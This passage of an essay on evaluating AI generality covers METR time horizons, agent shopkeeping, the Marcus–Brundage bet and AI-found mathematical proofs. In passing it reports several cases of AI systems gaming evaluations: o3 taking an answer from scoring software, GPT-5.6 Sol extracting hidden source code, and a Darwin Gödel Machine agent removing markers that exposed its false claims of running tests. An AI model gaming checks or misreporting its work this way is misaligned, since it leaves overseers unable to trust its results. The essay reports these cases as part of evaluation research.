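External memory can do much better when engineers design the whole system around it. The competition entry that Frieder describes scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without changing any weights in response to the test games. In a simplified example, the agent presses a key three times, sees a blue square move left each time, and records that rule as confirmed. It guesses that touching a red square wins the level, tries it, and records the guess as ruled out. It also writes and saves a script that finds a path through the maze. When the context window fills up, the agent continues in a new one with the same files, so it doesn't have to test the key again.

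The system's ARC-AGI-2 version uses several agents that write and test programs separately, and another that revises their answers. It scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

Weight changes made before the test still contributed. The developers trained a component on recordings of earlier runs to make the model generate text faster, and one of their chosen ARC-AGI-3 entries switches after six hours to weights from reinforcement learning. So the files hold what the system learned about each test game, but its general skill at investigating games came partly from training. The files also cover only one game's rules, learned over a few hours. This doesn't show whether they would make the agent better at its hundredth game than at its first, which is the question Patel cares about.

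*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports an even larger effect on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% in a harness where it keeps a memory and a working model of the game, and states a prediction with every batch of moves. The memory and the game model can't account for the whole rise from 13.3%, since OpenAI's two settings had already raised Sol's score to 38.3%.

### Whether external memory is as good as changed weights

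An employer has little reason to care where an assistant stores what it knows. Files have some advantages, since a manager can read them, correct mistakes in them, or give them to another copy of the assistant the same day. They can hold facts and, for practical purposes, skills, such as a tested program for solving a type of puzzle.

Patel's saxophone example is less convincing than it looks. Written notes can't turn a beginner into a saxophonist, but they do help a professional who needs to know that this band plays the second chorus quietly. On many jobs a language model is more like the professional. It can already edit, for example, but needs to learn what a particular client wants. Notes should work well for that if the client's taste can be put into words, which Patel doubts.

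The case for storing what a model learns in its weights is strongest when the job requires a skill the model doesn't have, or when experience of some cases should help with different ones. The puzzles in *Continual-ARC* share many building blocks, so good notes on the old rules could have helped with the new ones. The notes didn't measurably help, although the uncertainty in GLM's result allows for a saving of up to 16%. This is evidence against treating notes and weights as equivalent kinds of memory, but it comes mostly from small models on easy puzzles. A stronger model may already have the general skills that Qwen gained from training, in which case changing its weights would add less.

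### A test that would settle the matter

The test by Lenton and colleagues has most of what a decisive test needs, but it has no human learners. A fuller version could use an invented insurance company, with forms and claims rules written after the system's training ended. The system and 30 people new to insurance would handle the same claims for eight weeks and get the same feedback. Evaluators would plot the accuracy of the system and the people on new claims against the number of claims they had handled. They would also plot the accuracy of a copy of the system whose memory they wiped every night. The results might look like these made-up figures.

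| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human novices | 45% | 70% | 85% |
| AI system | 75% | 78% | 79% |
| Same system, memory wiped nightly | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Here the system outperforms the people in week 1, so a single test then would have favoured it, but by the last week the people do better. The system has gained 4 of the 25 points it could have gained (16%), while the people have gained 40 of 55 (73%).

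The company should change some rules halfway through, to test whether the system and the people notice. Part of the job should be hard to put into words, such as writing letters the way one manager likes them. In week 9, everyone would start on a new kind of insurance, to show whether experience with the old kind helps. Evaluators would also repeat tests of unrelated skills from before the job began, and bring back the first week's claims two months later. The people should take these tests as well, because they also forget.

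If the system's accuracy rose about as much as the novices' and it kept its older skills, Patel's objection would fail for that kind of job, even if the system's weights never changed. If it improved only on claims like those it had already seen, it would have stored useful records without getting much better at insurance work.

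## Testing performance on long, open-ended work

A clerk can settle an insurance claim in minutes, and the company's rules determine the right decision. Other work, such as finding out why customers are leaving, takes days and has a vaguer goal. To test AI systems on such work, evaluators have given agents tasks that take skilled people many hours, and a few have put agents in charge of a business.

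### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that caught o3 taking an answer from the scoring software, measures ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The measurement has four steps:

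1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. The agent attempts every task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
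4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The curve is a logistic one based on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. For P to be 0.8 at 25 minutes, (25/137)^k has to equal 1/4, which makes k about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

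The same formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

### The figures for recent models

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the task set has few very long tasks and METR had to guess how long some of them take people. Wikipedia's *METR* gives an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 of 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

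Press accounts give GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. The day before Astra's release, METR's results page had no figure for it, and the latest model listed was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. The press figures should count as unconfirmed, and they are so close to those for Opus 4.6 that someone may have confused the two models.

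GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how fragile these figures have become. When METR (2026) tested it in June, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, Sol's 50% horizon is about 11 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and it warns that its task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

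### What the horizon leaves out

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if many people fail them. Allowing for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is more dependable, since estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

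The same increase in human time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

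METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of anyone's job. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee might finish the same work much sooner. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which a program can pass even if it is too muddled for a colleague to maintain.

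### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any error ruins the job, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of finishing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent fails almost two jobs in three, although it rarely makes a mistake on any given step. To finish 80% of the jobs, it would have to get each step right 98.9% of the time.

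An AI system can also succeed by catching its mistakes. If it notices and fixes four errors out of five, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and it finishes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of 20-step jobs. People depend on this too. For example, a bookkeeper makes typing errors all day and finds most of them when the accounts don't balance.

Real failures are less random than this calculation assumes. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's was less than a fifth, and by METR's earlier estimate, Opus 4.6's was about a fourteenth. Some short tasks must be much harder for these models than their length suggests, and some long ones much easier.

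METR's repeated attempts show the same thing. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed six times in a row on only one task in 64.

### Closed problems and office work

OpenAI's launch figures for Astra show a wide gap between its scores on problems with a single correct answer and on tasks that resemble a job. The table gives scores in per cent, and the last column has the best score OpenAI listed for any Claude model.

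| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 83.0 | 97.6 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6 | 96.0 | 93.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| Database migration (OpenAI's own test) | 42.7 | 63.9 | 57.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Data science (OpenAI's own test) | 30.5 | 40.9 | 34.7 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 41.4 | 31.4 |

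The low scores can improve. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, because each test's makers choose how difficult it is and how to mark it. OSWorld, for instance, gives partial credit, so Astra's score of 72.6% doesn't mean it finished 72.6% of the tasks.

Newer models still score low on some realistic work. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, reports that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of the tasks in a benchmark of legal work created by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. GPT-5.4 had completed none in March, though the two results seem to come from different versions of the benchmark.

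Evidence from actual jobs is rarer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without help, the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Some researchers' agents nevertheless cost $23,000 a day. An agent that fails half the time can be worth paying for if a person can quickly spot the failures.

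Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that the chart implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the companies' estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Part of that gap comes from Naam's method. Naam projected the 26.7 hours from an index that combines many benchmarks, and METR did not measure it. METR once estimated 63 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is only about five times OpenAI's 12 minutes, but Opus 4.6 is an older model, so the gap may be larger for current ones. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do as described, which would lower a person's success rate too. Still, an agent that needs supervision after 12 minutes is far from able to take over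 a project.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Running a business requires many small decisions, and the result is easy to measure. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. In about a month, the shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800.

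The model lost the most money on metal cubes, which it bought as novelties and sold below cost. It gave discounts to staff who talked it into them, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. Anthropic attributed some of this to training that made the model too accommodating, and some to missing tools, such as a record of past dealings with customers.

Later that year Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what each item had cost, and made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting. With these changes the agent stopped pricing carelessly and the shop mostly made money, but people could still talk the agent into bad deals. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, and the machine lost more than $1,000.

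These models were much weaker than Astra, so the losses are weak evidence of how Astra would perform. The experiment is worth repeating because it includes customers who argue, lie and make jokes, and most benchmarks don't.

### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage is an attempt to settle in advance what would count as general ability. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, shortened here:

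1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
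6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in plain language.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The judges may allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he does. Those stakes would be fair if Brundage's chance of winning were about 91%.

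The judges don't seem to have issued a ruling. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026, he knew of no task that any AI had completed. The strongest cases against his count are tasks 4 and 10. For task 4, Astra mastered ARC's unfamiliar games, but these are tiny compared with most video games. For task 10, it formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. So no task has been confirmed as completed, though these two may be close.

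Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of human ability. An AI that completed the six easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four to pass. Even if it could formalise any proof, it would also have to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a great discovery. Hardly anyone could pass, so a system could fail and still be as general as most people.

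### Whether AI improves only where answers are easy to check

Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, so it might bring progress in mathematics and programming but not in judgment or taste. Marcus has similarly argued that reasoning models do best in closed domains, where developers can generate and check unlimited practice problems. If this is right, Astra's results in mathematics are very weak evidence of how well it will do as a manager.

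Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added work that is harder to score, such as designing a new test for AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

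Todd's reply to Marcus's kind of argument is that being worse at something is different from not improving at it. He gives several examples of improvement:

- **Philosophical argument.** In a benchmark called LMCA, experts rate more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models rate the same arguments, and their ratings have moved steadily closer to the experts' over three years. METR (2026) included LMCA among the five tasks it gave Opus 5.5 in September.
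- **Research taste.** Another benchmark asks a model to design experiments for improving an AI system. A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same result. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026.
- **Finance.** The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, he said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months.
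- **Writing.** In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

Todd also reports that about a fifth of books in 2026 were more than 25% AI-generated and that these books brought in about a tenth of revenue. This shows that people buy them, but not that they are good. The quiz is better evidence of quality, though a reader who prefers one passage might not want to read 300 pages in the same style.

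Todd's harder problem is that he can only cite tasks that somebody has found a way to score. A computer can compare a model's ratings with the experts' in LMCA, or measure the computing power an experiment used, so a developer could train a model on either task. Neither result shows progress in choosing a research direction whose value will become clear in ten years. Sceptics can't show a lack of progress either, for the same reason.

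The claim that AI improves only on verifiable tasks is therefore false if "verifiable" means mathematics and code. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that progress is slower where good work is hard to recognise. Todd accepts that this may be true of research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, but he thinks these skills are only a couple of years behind, partly because training on checkable tasks also improves performance on other tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz is more cautious and expects trends on hard-to-judge tasks to remain difficult to establish.

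### Finding the cause of a failure

An agent that fails at a job may lack the ability, lack reliability, or lack something any worker would need. Suppose it refunds a customer the wrong amount. The evaluator can run the same task ten times. If the agent gets it right eight times, it can do the task but not reliably, and a second check on each refund may fix the problem.

If the agent fails all ten times, the evaluator should check what information it had. The discount policy may have been in an email the agent couldn't open, or perhaps only someone in accounts knew it. A capable new employee without the policy would fail too. The evaluator can supply the policy and run the task again, and can give a person the same files and permissions for comparison. This is also a fair way to test the shopkeeping agent, whose pricing improved once it could see what its stock had cost.

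A failure that persists after all of this is evidence of a missing ability. It counts against generality if the agent also fails at other jobs that need the same ability, such as noticing when a customer is lying, and if most people can do those jobs. A repeated failure at refunds alone could come from an odd screen layout. The cause hardly matters under OpenAI's economic definition, because an employer who can't rely on the agent to make refunds will keep paying a person to make them.

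## Judging what AI's mathematical discoveries show

In autumn 2026, while agents were still failing at ordinary office tasks, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results bear on an old prediction that a machine can only rearrange what people have put into it.

In 1843, Ada Lovelace made an early version of the argument that computers can't produce anything original, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had no pretensions to originate anything. The best-known modern version comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins pieces of text according to how likely they are to occur together, without regard to meaning. Many people took the phrase to mean that models could only produce variations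 on what they had read, though the paper didn't list theorems that models would never prove.

Nearly every human proof also recombines known ideas in a loose sense, so the prediction needs a stricter reading before anyone can test it. One reasonable reading is that a model can't find a correct argument that nobody has written down and that experts have tried and failed to find.

### Four results

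| Problem | What it asks | Answer | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Must the time needed for a certain logic puzzle grow exponentially? | No | OpenAI, 26 October |
| Riemann hypothesis | Does the number of primes always stay close to a simple prediction? | Yes | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, 20 November |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | How fast does the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grow? | As n^2.25 | OpenAI, 24 November |
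| Invariant subspace problem | Does every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space map some smaller part of it into itself? | No | Anthropic, 2 December |

Doubling the size of the tables multiplies the work by 8 with the school method and about 4.8 with the best possible one. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The invariant subspace paper is five pages long and signed by Claude. It builds a counterexample, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

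### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains the logic puzzle, called 3-SAT, with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 up, switch 4 down or switch 9 up", and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Problems in chip design and scheduling can take this form.

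Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Researchers had found shortcuts, but the time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. Their hypothesis is that, for some fixed c greater than 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches. OpenAI's model found a method that takes 2^o(n) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c greater than 0, the method takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

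OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and release the result. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. OpenAI didn't pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

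OpenAI also had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a mathematical argument. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the statement that the Lean code proves. That statement gives a slightly weaker bound on running time than OpenAI's paper does, but still refutes the hypothesis.

Szeider also calculated that the method is no faster than trying every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so nobody will ever use this method for scheduling. The refutation still holds, because the hypothesis is about what happens as puzzles grow without limit. But the result shows what is possible in principle, and a headline about a "faster algorithm" would mislead.

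Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day after OpenAI. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. According to the paper's page, the text is mainly AI-generated and the contributor understands "some parts" of it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, imagines that each whole number x above 1 has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances as far as a million gives a prediction of about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the prediction is off by 129. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error for numbers up to n never gets much bigger than √n, which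 is 1,000 when n is a million. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the error shrinks as a proportion of the total, but that result allows much larger errors.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude. Mathematicians had long before proved a similar hypothesis for a system that uses polynomials in place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity.

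*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. For example, it proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each standing in for multiplicity, and said how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

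Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, says that current AI could not have done it alone. He may be right about this proof, which took months of expert guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself than the Riemann proof, which shows what a model can do with an excellent mathematician. The main account of who did what in that proof comes from the mathematician, who works for the company that makes the model.

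Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them within a day:

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
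- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical.
- **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one.

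The last question matters because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. But Breitner, who built one of the two verified checkers, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hadn't seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to.

A Lean check covers only the Lean proof. Torres describes a paper showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof. The written proof could therefore contain an undetected error, even though the theorem is true. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because it had no written version.

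### Why memory can't explain the results

Contamination can't account for these proofs, because nobody had written down the answers. Hundreds of papers had wrongly assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so a model that repeated what it had read would have supported it.

There is no sign that Claude had seen Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo wrote without AI and which takes a different approach from Claude's proof. A few mathematicians had been reading the draft for months, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it hours after Alpöge's announcement. Readers soon reported problems in it, and a flawed draft wouldn't have supplied a proof that passes every checker.

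Selective reporting is a more serious worry. Companies announce the problems their systems solve but don't usually list the ones they failed to solve. A system that attempted thousands of problems and solved the few that suited it would look better than it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That answers the charge that Anthropic chose an easy target afterwards, but readers still can't tell how often the system succeeds.

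### How new the ideas are

In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Williams says the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet what new ideas it contains. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao thought on first inspection that it drew on the full power of the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. Marcus had not heard of any new concepts in it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make its ideas easier to find.

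Mathematicians have had more time to examine a weaker result from October. OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which limits the error in estimates of the number of primes to roughly n^(7/8) instead of √n. Experts had expected even this to require new concepts, but the proof used existing ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Specialists had known those ideas for years without finding the connection, and mathematicians would normally regard finding it as a major discovery, though a defender of the parrot theory could call it recombination.

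Another October proof, which settles the Unique Games Conjecture, seems to contain a stranger construction. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is very hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than existing methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote to her husband that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information, and that the code was neither of the standard ones (quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). This was one expert's reaction on the first night, but it is direct evidence against the claim that models only reuse familiar constructions.

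Some critics object that AI's mathematical discoveries are not real advances until people understand them. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. That may be a good account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't show that the system lacked ability, just as a chemist's poor explanation of a cure wouldn't stop the cure from working.

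The strict version of the old prediction is false, because models have found correct arguments that experts had sought for decades. The weaker claim that models rarely produce ideas as original as the best human ones remains open until mathematicians understand more of the proofs.

### Strength where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because a computer can check proofs. Marcus points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, and that biology and business have nothing similar.

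The results give this argument some support. Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be withdrawn, while several without one have. So even within mathematics, the models are less dependable when no program checks them. They also did badly at exposition, which Lean doesn't score. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and Impagliazzo had much the same trouble with the first version of OpenAI's refutation. A good mathematician who had found either argument could normally have explained it to a colleague. Still, when Moshkovitz asked Astra to state two of the paper's main claims properly, it pieced them together from scattered passages, so the bad exposition may partly reflect what the developers trained the models for.

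Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an amazing result that led to little else. The comparison is too harsh, since language models also write software and answer legal questions, though not always well. But Marcus is right that a proof is little evidence of ability at unrelated work. Kai Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A system's ability at other tasks therefore has to be tested directly.

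Anthropic used internal models for its refutation, the Riemann proof and the invariant subspace result. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that OpenAI's refutation also came from an internal system. These results show what some AI systems could do by late 2026, but they are not evidence about every deployed system and can't settle whether Brockman and Huang were right about GPT-6 Astra in September.

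### Solving a problem and inventing one

People had already posed all four problems in the table and stated them exactly. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current models can't make the intellectual leap behind a truly new idea, however well they write code or solve complex problems (Imperatrice, 2026, *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*). Newton's work on the Moon's orbit began with such a leap. He thought that the force holding the Moon might be the one that makes an apple fall, and did the calculations later.

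ARC Prize has a similar view. According to Faisal, it thinks leading systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and it calls what remains the "invention gap". It hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test whether a system can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about sceptics who respond to each achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted it and naming something else AI hasn't done. The invention objection isn't merely a retreat of that kind, because it predates these proofs. Zahavy's argument was in print by August, and in 2025 Bennett already required an artificial scientist to choose its own questions.

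The usual reply is that few people invent concepts either. Most adults never come up with anything like the idea of gravity, and many good mathematicians spend their careers on other people's questions. This answers the claim that a system must invent concepts to match a typical person, but it doesn't help a system meet Bennett's standard. It also leaves out the smaller ways in which ordinary people invent. A nurse who notices that falls on a ward are more common after a change of medication has found a question that nobody assigned. Evaluators should look for that ability in AI systems before they look for discoveries like Newton's.

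Solving and inventing also overlap more than the objection suggests, because people often have to create new concepts to solve hard problems. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group while working out which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots. The code in the Unique Games proof could be a modest example of an AI doing the same, if mathematicians find other uses for it. There may also be examples among AI-designed learning algorithms.

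In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, a program that generated fruitful conjectures about networks. One was that the average number of steps between two points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. The mathematician Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Graffiti could do nothing outside its narrow field, so a system can produce good questions, as well as answers, without having general intelligence.

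A better test would look for useful ideas in many fields and would need a way to score them. For instance, a system could study a set of unfamiliar puzzles and write down one new concept to help solve them. Evaluators would give that concept to one group of people who hadn't seen the puzzles and a human-written concept to another group, then compare the two groups' results on a fresh set.

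## Testing whether AI systems can redesign their own architecture

An AI system's inventions in AI research could lead to better AI systems, which might then invent more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and ARC Prize is considering how a future benchmark could measure it now that Astra has mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games.

People use "self-redesign" to mean at least five things: editing a system's instructions and tools, tuning a model's training recipe, writing faster code for the same training, designing a new network, and replacing the method by which networks learn. Only designing a new network changes the architecture, which is the arrangement of a network's layers and how information passes between them.

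### Editing instructions and tools

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the change would help it reach its goals. Nobody has built a useful one, because such proofs are rarely feasible for real software, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a change would help.

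The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, evaluates code changes through trials instead of proofs. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive and shows it a record of its failures. The agent proposes and writes a change to its own code. The software tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent, because its descendants may do better. After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of a sample of real software bugs, up from 20%. On another benchmark, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

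The agents wrote themselves some useful tools, such as one for editing a few lines of a file without replacing the rest. But the weights of the language model inside them never changed, and the researchers supplied the benchmarks and the rule for choosing parent agents. When the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, one agent removed the markers that exposed the false claims.

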